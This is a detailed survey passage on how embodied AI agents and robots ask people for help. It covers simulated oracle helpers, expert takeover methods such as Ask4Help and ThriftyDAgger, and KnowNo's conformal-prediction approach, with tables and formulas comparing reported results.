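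Unusually, CAVEN's oracle can misread a question. It checks its own reading of the question, not the path that the agent forecast, so it can approve a wrong path or reject a right one. But Liu and colleagues trained the question-reading and question-writing networks together, and assumed that the oracle has access to the agent's location and to what the agent can see and hear. They kept the question-writing network's learning rate very low so that its sentences would stay close to natural language. Even so, the question-reading network was trained extensively on the output of this one network, experience that a person hearing the robot for the first time would lack.

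### Three permitted questions

In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to answer the robot's questions. In their task, Ask-to-Act, someone tells a robot in a simulated home to bring a cup and put it on the coffee table, but the home contains several cups. The robot has to find them, ask which one the person wants, and deliver it.

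The answering model receives the instruction, a text description of the scene, and the details of the target object. It replies only yes or no, and the agent may ask only about an object's appearance, location or size. Suppose a blue bowl and a red bowl are on the light table, and a red bowl and a yellow bowl are on the dark table. The agent asks, "Is it on the light table?" If the answer is no, the target is one of the two bowls on the dark table, and the agent can identify it by asking, "Is it the red bowl?"

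A language model generates the useful sequences of questions for each task before training, so training involves no live conversation. The software uses this list both to answer the agent and to reward it for asking well, which means the helper and the evaluator are the same program with the same privileged information.

Ramrakhya and colleagues restricted the questions because they wanted to be sure of judging each one correctly and because they considered open-ended question answering an unsolved research problem. The restriction also let them prepare the answers in advance. Running a language model alongside the simulator would have made the 50 million steps of training much slower.

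They tested the agent in new scenes, and then on new tasks that needed more questions than any in training.

| Agent | New scenes | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Their agent, trained without questions | 33.7% | 22.4% |
| The same base model, trained to copy example runs | 48.2% | 34.1% |
| GPT-4o, with examples and a text description of what it has found so far | 61.8% | 49.2% |
| Their agent | 89.8% | 65.2% |
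| GPT-4o, with examples and a text description of the whole scene | 96.2% | 94.7% |

The researchers report that their agent beat the baselines by 40.3 points in new scenes and 19.1 on new tasks. Those numbers do not match their detailed results, where the corresponding leads are 41.6 and 31.1 points over the agent that copied examples, and 28.0 and 16.0 over GPT-4o with a partial description. The gain is large by either set of numbers, but GPT-4o is now an old model, so we can infer little from the comparison about what current models could do without special training.

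A program that picked a cup at random and delivered it perfectly succeeded in 37.3% and 23.7% of tasks, and the agent that could not ask did no better. Ask-to-Act therefore measures asking directly, because an agent cannot find out which cup the person has in mind by looking around.

Ramrakhya and colleagues also trained agents that could ask up to four more questions than a task needed without penalty. Agents with larger allowances succeeded more often but also asked more questions relative to the minimum. They suggest that users could choose the allowance, since some people would accept more mistakes in return for fewer interruptions. However, the allowance was a weak limit. In new scenes, the agent in the table asked 2.6 times as many questions as it needed, probably because the penalty for each extra question was only 0.05, while the reward for success was 10.

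The answers are reliable partly because the agent and the records use the same vocabulary. The object names in Ask-to-Act include colours, as in "pink plate" and "grey hat". A person might call the same plate orange, or not know which table counts as the light one. The answering model cannot answer "What do you need it for?" or "Which one did you use yesterday?", although either question might identify the right object immediately.

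### A guide that can say anything

Sheng and colleagues removed these restrictions in simulation, so their agent can ask its guide anything. Besides the map and the shortest path, the guide receives the agent's current camera views, a picture of the route and the earlier conversation. In one run, the agent reached the end of a hallway and asked whether a wooden door was its destination or whether it should continue through an archway. In an answer that DialFRED's templates cannot express, the guide said that the door was not the destination and that the target was at the end of a picture-lined hallway beyond the archway.

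With this guide, the agent completed all 100 tasks in each of five sets and 99 in a sixth. It could ask up to ten questions about each target but averaged between 1.6 and 3.2 per task. In every recorded failure, including those in longer sequences of tasks, the agent had identified the right target but stopped too far away. For example, it stopped 0.73 metres from one bookcase when the limit was 0.25.

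In two studies that used CoIN-Bench, one of the six sets, the agents asked a similar number of questions but got very different amounts of help, because their guides knew different things. The agent in this benchmark hears only a category, such as "cabinet", and has to find one particular cabinet among several. The usual simulated user is a model that has a picture of the target. The agent in *ProCompNav* (2026) asked such a user 2.3 questions per task and succeeded in 17% of tasks with unfamiliar objects. Sheng and colleagues list that result beside their own 100%, which took 2.8 questions per task. But their guide also knew where the target was and how to get there, and their agent ran on a far more powerful model, so the 83-point gap does not measure how well each agent asks for help.

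The agent can also save what it learns. Sheng and colleagues sent it back to the same 100 Room-to-Room tasks with its stored images, places and conversations, but did not let it ask questions. It again succeeded every time, and its SPL rose from 82.2% to 93.3%. This is an easy test of memory, since the agent had already been to each destination. Still, people would expect a robot to remember where the bathroom is after they have explained it once, and most simulations erase everything between tasks.

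The physical tests were much more limited. A robot completed three tasks on one floor of a building over two days, and the researchers describe the runs without giving a success rate. On the first night it travelled about 87 metres from room 625 to a lift, asking for directions on the way. It then returned, found the door of room 625 closed, and asked someone nearby to open it. The next morning it checked which office the user meant and travelled about 60 metres to get there. These three successes show that the system can work outside a simulator, but they are far too few to compare with hundreds of simulated tasks, and they do not test what happens when a person gives poor directions.

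### Users with preferences and faults

In all of these tasks, the right answer is a fact about the building or the target. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) instead simulates people who answer according to their own tastes. The agent makes breakfast in a text-only kitchen. A language model plays one of 16 people, each with about 14 preferences, such as non-dairy milk or cereal in the bowl before the milk. The agent can ask anything, including open questions like "How would you like your eggs cooked?"

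An agent that never asked questions satisfied 28.6% of the preferences of people it had not met in training. Asking before every action raised this to 50.8% but took 22.4 questions per breakfast, which Patel and colleagues call impractical and overwhelming. An agent that they trained to ask more selectively satisfied 42.9% with 9.5 questions. A model that had the full list of preferences, and so didn't need to ask, still satisfied only 65.5%. It left out steps, such as buttering the toast after fetching the butter, and better answers cannot fix mistakes like that.

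The privileged information here is a list of preferences instead of a map, and the researchers wrote the list by hand. The simulated person answers questions from it, and the scoring program checks the breakfast against it. Because the list is fixed, the simulated person's preferences are settled before the robot asks and never change. Real people often don't know what they want until someone asks, and they sometimes change their minds when the food arrives.

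*Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) simulates people who have different personas, make controlled errors and depart from the plan. The roles are reversed, with the simulated person doing the cooking or housework while an AI assistant watches and advises. The best assistant, Claude Opus 5.5, got only 53.5% of the tasks finished in time, and assistants often responded too slowly to prevent a mistake. The same approach could produce a helper who misremembers where the cabinet is or answers a different question from the one the robot asked.

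### Language models compared with people

A language model gives a helper a large vocabulary and lets it respond to questions that its designers did not foresee. But the helper loses some of the consistency that made oracles attractive, because a model may reword its answer or change it from one run to the next. In *Benchmarking Interaction, Beyond Policy*, Zorzi, Taioli and colleagues (2026) criticised CoIN-Bench because this variation made its results impossible to reproduce. In their own test of asking, they averaged the results over three answering models, which reduces the influence of any one model but does not make the answers repeatable.

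A helper with access to the correct information can still give wrong answers. The original CoIN-Bench used a small vision-language model, LLaVA 1.6, both to describe the targets and to play the user. Five people who checked a sample of its descriptions found invented or imprecise details in 53% of them, compared with 5.6% of the descriptions that Zorzi and colleagues produced with a newer model. With the better descriptions, an existing agent's success rate rose from 7.4% to 10.5% on familiar objects and from 6.7% to 7.8% on unfamiliar ones. The check covered only the descriptions, but the same model answered the agent's questions from the same pictures, so some of the answers that the experiments treated as correct were probably wrong too.

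Two studies replaced the simulated user with real people on the same tasks. *Collaborative Instance Object Navigation* (2024), which introduced CoIN-Bench, reports 40 tasks in which people answered the agent's questions through a chat window. The results did not differ significantly from those with the simulated user, but this is weak evidence that the two are equivalent. The agent succeeded in only about 7% to 14% of CoIN-Bench tasks, so 40 tasks would yield roughly three to six successes, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

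Zorzi and colleagues' comparison is more sensitive because their test involves no navigation. The agent sees a series of pictures of similar objects, such as the same sofa in different colours. For each picture, it must either decide whether the object is the target or ask a question about the target. With the most detailed starting descriptions, an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash made 96% of its decisions correctly when models answered and 94% when people did. The results were similar with vaguer descriptions, where the answers matter more.

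For questions about what an object looks like, a good model seems to be a fair substitute for a person looking at it. In both studies, people had a picture of the target in front of them throughout, and in the CoIN-Bench study the researchers encouraged them to answer truthfully. Replacing the model with people changed the wording of the answers and lengthened the wait from about 2 seconds to between 4 and 15, but it did not change what the helper knew. By contrast, someone who has sent a robot to fetch a cabinet key from another room would have to describe the cabinet from memory.

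## Experts that take over the controls

A person who cannot describe the right cabinet may still be able to drive the robot to it. When an expert takes over, the robot cannot misinterpret an instruction, but the expert has to work harder, choosing every step, whereas one instruction in VNLA covered four. A human expert also has to work out where the robot is from its camera and learn how its controls respond.

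A program has neither difficulty and could finish most tasks alone, so a high success rate means little unless we know how much of the work the program did.

### An ask policy for a finished agent

*Ask4Help* (Singh, Weihs and colleagues, 2022) froze an existing agent called EmbCLIP, so that it stopped learning, and trained a small, separate ask policy. At each step, this policy reads the agent's internal memory and chooses whether the agent or the expert acts next. Engineers can therefore add the policy without retraining the agent. But the agent learns nothing from the help, so it may ask again from the same spot.

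The main task was object navigation, in which the agent has to find a named type of object in an unfamiliar simulated home and stop within a metre of it. During training, the expert was a route planner that knew the shortest path to the target. The ask policy learned by trial and error from a score. Added up over a whole task, the score is

$$R = -10F - A - 0.01n$$

where $F$ is 1 if the task fails, $A$ is 1 if the agent asks at least once, and $n$ is the number of steps the expert takes. A takeover of 17 steps costs 1.17 points. If it always led to success, it would be worth requesting whenever the agent's chance of failing alone was above about 12%.

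The first request is penalized as heavily as 100 steps of expert control. Singh and colleagues reasoned that once a person has stopped to help, one more action is little extra trouble. The penalties therefore discourage the policy from starting a takeover much more than from prolonging one.

Users differ in how much help they are willing to give, so the researchers trained one policy for 30 preferences. They varied the penalty for failure from 1 to 30 and kept the other penalties fixed. For each training task, the software picked one of these settings at random and gave the policy a list of 12 numbers representing it. A user can later choose a setting without retraining the policy. With a failure penalty of 30, a 17-step takeover is worthwhile if the risk of failure is above about 4%. With a penalty of 1, asking is never worthwhile, because the penalty for the first request already equals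 the penalty for failing. The setting stays fixed during a task, so it cannot reflect whether the user is busy when the robot asks.

### How much of the task the expert did

With help, the success rate in object navigation rose from 52% to 86%, and the expert took 13% of the steps. In room rearrangement, where the agent has to move objects until the room matches a picture, the success rate rose from 7% to 90.4%, and the expert took 39% of the steps.

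The 13% figure understates the expert's part in navigation because it is a share of all steps, which shrinks when the agent wanders. On average, the agent took 157 steps per task and the expert took 17. When Singh and colleagues replaced the trained agent with one that moved at random, the expert did almost everything and needed only 27 steps. The trained agent therefore saved the expert about ten steps per task. The expert's average of 17 steps includes tasks the agent finished alone, so when the agent did ask for help, the expert probably did most of the useful travelling.

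In another test, which limited the expert to 20 steps per task, the success rate fell from 86% to 70%. The average takeover had been shorter than 20 steps, so the drop suggests that some tasks had needed much longer takeovers. Good timing still helped, since the success rate under the same limit was 61% when the agent used a simpler rule and asked for help whenever its two most probable actions were nearly tied.

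In rearrangement, the expert's contribution is easier to separate from the timing, because the researchers also tried handing over control at random.

| Who acted | Expert's share of steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Agent only | 0% | 6.9% |
| Expert at random steps | 40% | 77.5% |
| Expert at random steps | 70% | 89.6% |
| Expert when the ask policy chose | 39% | 90.4% |
| Expert only | 100% | 92.8% |

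Random handovers produced about 71 of the 84 points gained, so most of the improvement came from having a very good expert do 40% of the work. The learned policy added about 13 points. It also matched random handovers that used the expert for 70% of the steps, and needing the expert less often would be valuable if the expert were a person.

### People in place of the planner

Singh and colleagues then asked 11 people from their research institute to act as the expert in 131 navigation tasks, without retraining the ask policy. When the agent asked for help, a red border appeared on the screen and the person steered with the keyboard. The researchers also ran the same tasks with the planner, and with versions of it that replaced some of its actions with random ones.

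| Expert | Expert's share of steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 55.7% |
| Route planner | 11.1% | 87.7% |
| People | 12.3% | 81.6% |
| Planner, 20% random actions | 11.8% | 84.0% |
| Planner, 40% random actions | 12.0% | 80.2% |
| Planner, 80% random actions | 19.9% | 61.8% |

People completed about eight fewer tasks than the planner. In many of their failures, they misjudged the distance and ended the task with the target in view but more than a metre away. A planner with exact coordinates doesn't make this mistake. Their routes were slightly more efficient than the planner's, with an SPL of 24.3% against 21.9%.

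The trial shows that a policy trained with a planner can work with people, but the people also had an advantage because their screen showed the home from above. Someone helping a real robot from another room might have only the camera image. The results also don't include how long each person took to respond.

The random errors did little harm until they made up most of the expert's actions. The planner computes a new route after each wrong step, so an occasional error mostly wastes time. As in the CAVEN noise test, random errors probably do less harm than a person's repeated mistakes would.

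### When a robot arm should hand over control

In research on robot arms, the software usually also records what the supervisor does during a takeover and uses it to retrain the robot, which should then need less help. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes robot-gated methods, in which the robot requests the takeover, from human-gated ones, in which the person decides when to step in. Human-gated methods such as HG-DAgger are simple, but someone has to watch the robot all the time.

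In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) built a robot-gated method that measures novelty and risk. To measure novelty, they train five copies of the robot's policy on different samples of human demonstrations and check how much the copies disagree. Risk is one minus the estimated chance that the robot will finish the task from its current state. The robot needs both measurements because a familiar situation can still be dangerous. In their main test, an arm had to pick up a ring and thread it onto a peg. The arm often reached the peg, but the ring could get wedged against the peg's side.

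The switching rule is

$$\text{hand over if } N > \delta_h \text{ or } R > \beta_h$$

$$\text{hand back if } \lVert a_r - a_h \rVert^2 < \delta_r \text{ and } R < \beta_r$$

where $N$ is novelty, $R$ is risk, $a_r$ is the action the robot would have taken and $a_h$ is the action the supervisor took. The robot regains control only when it roughly agrees with the supervisor and the risk is low.

The supervisor states how often they are willing to be interrupted, for example in 1% of time steps, and the software sets the thresholds $\delta_h$ and $\beta_h$ so that 1% of the states the robot has visited exceed each one. The robot regains control only once the risk falls below its median. This gap between the two risk thresholds prevents control from passing rapidly back and forth. Novelty triggered a handover in 1.15% of steps and risk in another 0.79%, so the total was nearly twice the chosen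 figure. The later method ConformalDAgger uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask.

The supervisor was a real person at a keyboard, but the simulation paused until they pressed a key. Hoque and colleagues did this so that differences in typing speed would not bias the results. The pause also meant that the ring could not slip while the supervisor was thinking, so in simulated time the person responded as fast as an oracle.

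After training with ThriftyDAgger, the robot completed the ring task alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger. The researchers concluded that the robot's requests were at least as informative as takeovers timed by an expert. But the totals in their appendix imply that the supervisor performed about 4,150 actions during ThriftyDAgger's training and about 1,700 during HG-DAgger's, so some of the lead may come from more teaching. When a physical surgical robot learned to route a cable around four pegs, the two methods received much closer amounts of teaching. Their results were also closer, with ThriftyDAgger succeeding alone in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10.

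### The cost of switching attention

Fewer, longer takeovers are better only if each interruption has a cost of its own. Hoque and colleagues write the supervisor's burden as

$$B = C(L + I)$$

where $C$ is the number of takeovers, $I$ is the number of actions in each one, and $L$ is the time lost in switching, counted in actions. SafeDAgger, an earlier robot-gated method, needed an average of 3.89 takeovers and 19.8 human actions per successful attempt while it was learning the ring task. ThriftyDAgger needed 0.88 takeovers but 43.6 actions. By this formula, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden only if a switch costs more than about eight actions.

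The researchers left $L$ as an unknown, but their user study gives some idea of its size. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. A chime signaled when they should leave the game and help a robot. An action in this study took about two seconds, so eight would take about 16.

| Method | Takeovers | Time spent controlling robots | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found |
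|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 448 s | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 415 s | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 365 s | 9.2 | 33.0 |

ThriftyDAgger did best on every measure. Most of its advantage in the card game came from giving participants more free time, so fewer interruptions may not be the main reason for the higher scores. Each session lasted a little over ten minutes, and participants had more time for the card game when they spent less time controlling robots. Per minute of free time, they found about 6.4 pairs with SafeDAgger and 6.5 with LazyDAgger, even though SafeDAgger interrupted them more than twice as often as LazyDAgger. They found 7.6 with ThriftyDAgger.

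The interruptions had a clearer effect on how people felt. Participants rated SafeDAgger as more frustrating and mentally demanding than LazyDAgger or ThriftyDAgger, and felt that the robots kept asking for help in very similar situations. HG-DAgger also scored badly, although it never interrupted anyone. Participants had no card game to play in that condition, but they found it tiring to watch three robots at once.

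### A person chooses when, a program chooses how

In the four simulated tasks in *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a human operator decides when the robot needs correcting and presses a key, and a built-in expert model then supplies the corrective actions. Each task has its own expert, which the researchers trained by trial and error with detailed rewards for progress. Once an expert succeeded about half the time, they began adding random errors to its actions so that it would learn to recover from bad positions.

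This makes the corrections consistent and leaves the timing to people, whose inconsistency is the subject of the study. Zhang and colleagues measured that inconsistency rather than simulating it. They showed two operators 100 videos of robots failing, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would step in. For both operators, more than half of the interventions differed by over a third of a second between viewings, whereas a program that follows a fixed rule would choose the same frame every time. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

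Inconsistent timing matters because GAINS treats an intervention as a sign that the robot has just done something wrong. The robot gains 10 points for success and loses 1 for the step before an intervention. If the operator steps in early one time and late another, the same movement may be penalised only once. GAINS estimates the range of possible results for each action, where many methods learn only the average, and chooses the action whose worse outcomes are least bad.

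The robot pushed boxes to their targets in 94% of attempts, a much higher success rate than the other methods achieved. But Zhang and colleagues did not compare consistent with inconsistent timing, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from coping with inconsistency. When they removed parts of the method one at a time, success fell by 30.7% without an adjustment for rare, large rewards. That adjustment would be useful even with a perfectly consistent operator.

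The evidence with fully human help comes from two physical tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, in which people chose both when to step in and what corrections to make. GAINS passed 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes of training. The physical tests also suggest that results with built-in experts may not carry over to human help. On the two easiest simulated tasks, AWAC, a method that relies on imitating good actions, did about as well as GAINS. The researchers think this was because the built-in experts were so reliable. With human corrections on the spoon task, AWAC became unstable. The researchers suggest that it wrongly estimated which actions were worth copying, although less reliable corrections could also have contributed.

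### How human takeovers differ from scripted ones

Late takeovers are worse for training. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) trained a simulated humanoid with equal amounts of help from a scripted expert that stepped in after different delays. The average score was 4,165 with short delays and 3,343 with long ones. An expert that steps in just before a crash shows the robot how to avoid that crash, but not how to avoid drifting towards it.

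People who supervised a simulated car for the same study sometimes intervened late because they reacted slowly, and sometimes because they were waiting to see whether the car would recover. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) found that experienced operators waited longer than novices before helping a robot explore a tunnel. The 27 participants helped by giving the robot a destination instead of taking the controls. In one of the four tunnels, the robot explored more when nobody intervened. Most participants said they would rather have the robot ask for help.

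People also make worse corrections than scripted experts. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people familiar with remote control as they corrected a simulated arm in 24 training runs. The researchers scored each correction by how many steps the robot would then need to reach its goal, compared with the best available action, which scores 1. The human corrections averaged 3.16. When people demonstrated a whole task from the start, their actions averaged 1.91, so taking over partway through seems to be harder. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal than when the person stepped in.

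Part of the difficulty may be the sudden change of control. In *BlenDAgger*, Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) mixed the person's commands with the robot's instead of giving the person full control. When two of the researchers provided the corrections, robots trained this way succeeded at least 30 percentage points more often on two physical tasks than robots trained with full takeovers. With corrections from 14 novices, both methods produced smaller improvements. Experiments with scripted experts don't capture this difference in skill, and some studies use no people. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) presents a way for robots to learn when to request a takeover, and lists the lack of human experiments as a limitation.

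The choice of simulated expert can change which training method appears best. Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise six methods on two tasks, then repeated the comparison with three simulated supervisors. All three made imperfect corrections, but they stepped in at different times. The first did so at random, the second when the robot's current action was poor, and the third when the robot had stopped making progress. Only the third produced the same ranking of the six methods as the people did. The second made HG-DAgger look better than it should have. Even the most realistic supervisor was bad at predicting individual takeovers. It caught 61% of the moments when people were in control, but people were in control in only 17.5% of the moments it picked.

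## Conformal prediction: offering a person a choice of actions

Choosing from a short list of actions is much easier for a person than taking over the controls, but someone has to decide what goes on the list. A list that is too short may leave out the right action, but if it is too long, or the robot shows it too often, the person might as well do the planning.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, which makes these decisions for robots that plan with a large language model. Language models can be confident and wrong, so a robot that asks for help only when its model's confidence is low will miss some of its mistakes. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns the model's scores into a set of options that contains the right one with a probability the user chooses. For example, Princeton University's *How do you make a robot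 smarter?* notes that people would tolerate far fewer errors from a surgical robot than from one that cleans a living room.

### Two bowls and a microwave

Suppose a person tells a kitchen robot, "Place the bowl in the microwave, please", and there are two bowls on the counter, one metal and one plastic. KnowNo handles the instruction in five steps:

1. The language model receives the instruction, a text description of the scene and a few examples from other scenes. It writes four different actions the robot could take next, labelled A to D.
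2. The program adds option E, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order so that the model's preference for certain letters does less harm.
3. The program asks the model which option is correct and records the probability the model gives to each of the five letters. These probabilities are the scores.
4. The program keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold. The options it keeps are the prediction set.
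5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person.

Ren and colleagues illustrate this with a threshold of 0.21.

| Option | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.44 | Yes |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.41 | Yes |
| Put the plastic bowl in the recycling bin | 0.08 | No |
| Put the metal bowl in the landfill bin | 0.03 | No |
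| An option not listed here | 0.04 | No |

(The illustration leaves out the fifth option, which would score 0.04 because the scores add up to 1.) The model turns the two remaining options into a question, "Which one, plastic or metal?", and the person chooses plastic.

The program scores letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length. A model can give "put all the blocks in the bowl" a lower probability than a shorter sentence just because it has more words. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences instead, the robot asked for help with every instruction that contained a vague number, compared with 79% with letters, and the average list grew from 2.17 options to 4.06.

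The fifth option, "an option not listed here", ensures that one of the five is always right, even if the model did not generate the right action. When the fifth option is the correct one, the person has to say what the robot should do, which takes more effort than picking from a list.

### Choosing the threshold

The threshold comes from a calibration set, a collection of example scenarios in which someone has already marked the right option. For each one, the program calculates a nonconformity score:

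$$\kappa_i = 1 - \hat{f}(x_i)_{y_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the text given to the model in scenario $i$, including the five options, $y_i$ is the right option, and $\hat{f}(x_i)_{y_i}$ is the score the model gave that option. A high nonconformity score means the model rated the right option as unlikely.

The user chooses an error rate $\epsilon$, such as 0.2 for a target of 80%. With $N$ calibration scenarios, the program finds

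$$\hat{q} = \text{the } \frac{\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil}{N} \text{ quantile of } \kappa_1, \dots, \kappa_N$$

The half-brackets mean "round up". In practice, the program sorts the nonconformity scores from lowest to highest, and $\hat{q}$ is the one in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$. The prediction set for a new scenario $x$ is

$$C(x) = \{\, y : \hat{f}(x)_y \ge 1 - \hat{q} \,\}$$

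An invented calibration set of ten scenarios shows how this works.

| Scenario | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the right option | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Nonconformity score | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

For a target of 80%, 11 × 0.8 is 8.8, which rounds up to 9. The ninth-lowest nonconformity score is 0.79, so the threshold is 1 − 0.79, or 0.21, the same as in the microwave example.

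Conformal prediction then guarantees this coverage:

$$P\big(y_{\text{test}} \in C(x_{\text{test}})\big) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

The list for a new scenario contains the right option with at least the chosen probability. If the new scenario is of the same kind as the ten old ones, its nonconformity score is equally likely to take any of the 11 positions when all 11 scores are sorted. In nine of those positions the score is no higher than 0.79, so the right option is on the list. The coverage is therefore 9/11, or about 82%. The formula uses $N+1$ rather than $N$ because it counts the new scenario too.

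A higher target lowers the threshold. At 90%, the program uses the tenth score, 0.88, and the threshold drops to 0.12, but the robot would still list only the same two bowls. At 95%, the program would need an eleventh score, and there are only ten, so the robot would have to list all five options every time. A 95% target needs at least 19 calibration scenarios.

A low target can leave the list empty. At 60%, the threshold rises to 0.49, and neither bowl reaches it. KnowNo's rule still sends this case to the person, who then has no options to choose from.

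Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that the coverage guarantee holds however bad the model is. If the scores were random, the lists would contain random options, but they would be long enough to include the right one as often as promised. A bad model therefore takes more of the person's time, because the robot asks more questions and offers more options.

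The guarantee is also an average over all scenarios. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a method that has 90% coverage because it is always right for 90% of people and always wrong for the other 10%. Something similar could happen with KnowNo. In one kitchen scenario, the robot was told to put the soda in the drawer, but there were two drawers. Its list contained a single option, which used the top drawer. The person happened to want that drawer, so the robot got it right without asking. Ren and colleagues attribute the single option to the model's bias towards top drawers. Someone who always meant the middle drawer could get the wrong result much more often than the target suggests.

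### A guarantee for one calibration set

The coverage formula also averages over calibration sets. A robot's owner would probably collect only one set and keep using it, and a set of ten scenarios could easily be unrepresentative. If many owners each collected ten scenarios and aimed for 80% coverage, about one in ten of them would have a robot whose lists contained the right option less than two-thirds of the time.

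Ren and colleagues dealt with this by using a result from Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012), which applies to a single calibration set $Z$:

$$P\big(y_{\text{test}} \in C(x_{\text{test}}) \mid Z\big) \ge \mathrm{Beta}^{-1}_{N+1-v,\,v}(\delta), \qquad v = \lfloor (N+1)\hat{\epsilon} \rfloor$$

The Beta distribution describes how coverage varies between calibration sets. The right-hand side is the level that coverage falls below with probability $\delta$, the risk of an unlucky set that the user is willing to accept. To get the coverage they want, users have to calibrate with an error rate, $\hat{\epsilon}$, that is lower than their target $\epsilon$.

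The researchers used 400 scenarios and set $\delta$ to 0.01. With these numbers, the program has to calibrate for about 89% coverage so that 99 out of 100 calibration sets will give at least 85%. It therefore uses the 357th-lowest nonconformity score instead of the 341st, which makes the lists slightly longer. With more data, the safety margin can be smaller. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 examples, which for a 90% target typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%.

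Labelling 400 scenarios took Ren and colleagues about an hour and a half when each scenario involved one decision, and about four hours when each involved several. They imagine that a home robot would collect its examples from its user, who would reveal what they wanted in each one. That is a lot of help to ask for before the robot starts work, and the help rates in the experiments do not include it.

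### Tasks with several steps

Sorting three objects takes several decisions, and one wrong decision makes the task fail. If a robot made three decisions, each with 85% coverage and independent errors, all three lists would contain the right option in about 61% of tasks. But the decisions are not independent, because what the robot sees at the second step depends on what it did at the first. They therefore do not meet the assumption behind the coverage guarantee.

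Ren and colleagues solved both problems by treating the whole sequence of decisions as one calibration example. They score it by its lowest step:

$$\hat{f}(\bar{x})_{\bar{y}} = \min_{t}\ \hat{f}(x^t)_{y^t}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the series of texts given to the model, $\bar{y}$ is the series of right options, and $t$ is the step. If the right options score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the sequence scores 0.3, and its nonconformity score is 0.7. The program then sets the threshold in the usual way.

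The robot cannot know the lowest score while it is working because it has not seen the later steps. It can still apply the same threshold at each step, because the lowest score reaches the threshold only if every score does. With a target of 75%, in at least 75% of tasks every list will contain the right option. Later planners such as *CoFineLLM* (2025) use the same worst-step score.

The disadvantage is that the hardest step in each calibration task determines the threshold for all the steps. The robot therefore asks more questions at easy steps than it would if those steps had their own threshold.

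### From coverage to task success

Coverage means that the right option is on the list, but the user wants the robot to finish the task. To connect coverage to task completion, Ren and colleagues consider everything that can happen at a single decision.

| What the list contains | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the right option | The robot acts without asking | Success |
| The right option and at least one other | The robot asks, and **the person picks the right option** | Success |
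| One wrong option | The robot acts without asking | Failure |
| Several wrong options, or none | The robot asks, and the person halts it | Failure |

The robot therefore succeeds whenever the right option is on the list:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(y \in C,\ |C| = 1) + P(y \in C,\ |C| > 1) = P(y \in C) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

where $|C|$ is the number of options on the list.

The term for lists with several options depends on accurate human help. Conformal prediction can only put the right option on the list that the person sees. The proof counts every such case as a success because it treats the person as an oracle who will then choose correctly. If they choose the metal bowl by mistake, the task fails even though the list included the right option. The algorithm in the conference version of the paper explicitly states that help is "always assumed to provide the correct label".

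The person also has to recognise when none of the options is right and halt the robot instead of accepting the closest one. The task still fails, but the robot does not take a wrong action. The guarantee counts halts and wrong actions equally as failures. A target of 85% allows up to 15% of tasks to fail, and it does not limit how many of those failures are dangerous actions, such as putting metal in a microwave.

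For tasks with several steps, the same argument applies at each step. The calibration sequences contain what the robot would see if every earlier action had been correct, so the argument holds only as long as the robot has made no wrong moves. A wrong choice by the person could put the robot in a situation that the calibration set did not cover.

Some instructions have more than one acceptable answer. If someone asks for a soda, either a Coke or a Sprite may do. Ren and colleagues handle this by calibrating with the acceptable option that the model scores highest. In tasks with several steps, the person must also choose that option, so the robot lists the options in order of score and asks the person to take the first acceptable one. A person who would accept the Coke but picks the Sprite further down the list breaks an assumption of the proof, though they are unlikely to see their choice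 as an error.

### Blocks, bowls and vague instructions

The main comparison in the experiments was with Simple Set, which uses the same scores without calibration. It adds options to the list, starting with the highest score, until the scores add up to more than the target. With a target of 90%, it would add both microwave options, which total 0.85, and then the recycling bin. It works well only if the model's scores are accurate probabilities.

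Ren and colleagues began with a simulated arm, a table, three blocks and three bowls. A program picked a goal at random and made the instruction vague in one of three ways. It could describe an object indirectly, for example by calling a bowl a "receptacle" (attribute ambiguity), replace a number with a phrase like "a few" (numeric), or replace an exact position with a phrase like "next to" (spatial). The program's original goal determined the right answer, so the "human" in this experiment was an oracle.

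KnowNo's success rate was closer overall to the 85% target than those of the other methods, which the researchers tested 200 times on each kind of ambiguity. The amount of help KnowNo needed varied widely.

| Ambiguity | Average number of options listed | Help rate (share of tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 1.18 | 18% |
| Spatial | 2.23 | 69% |
| Numeric | 2.17 | 79% |

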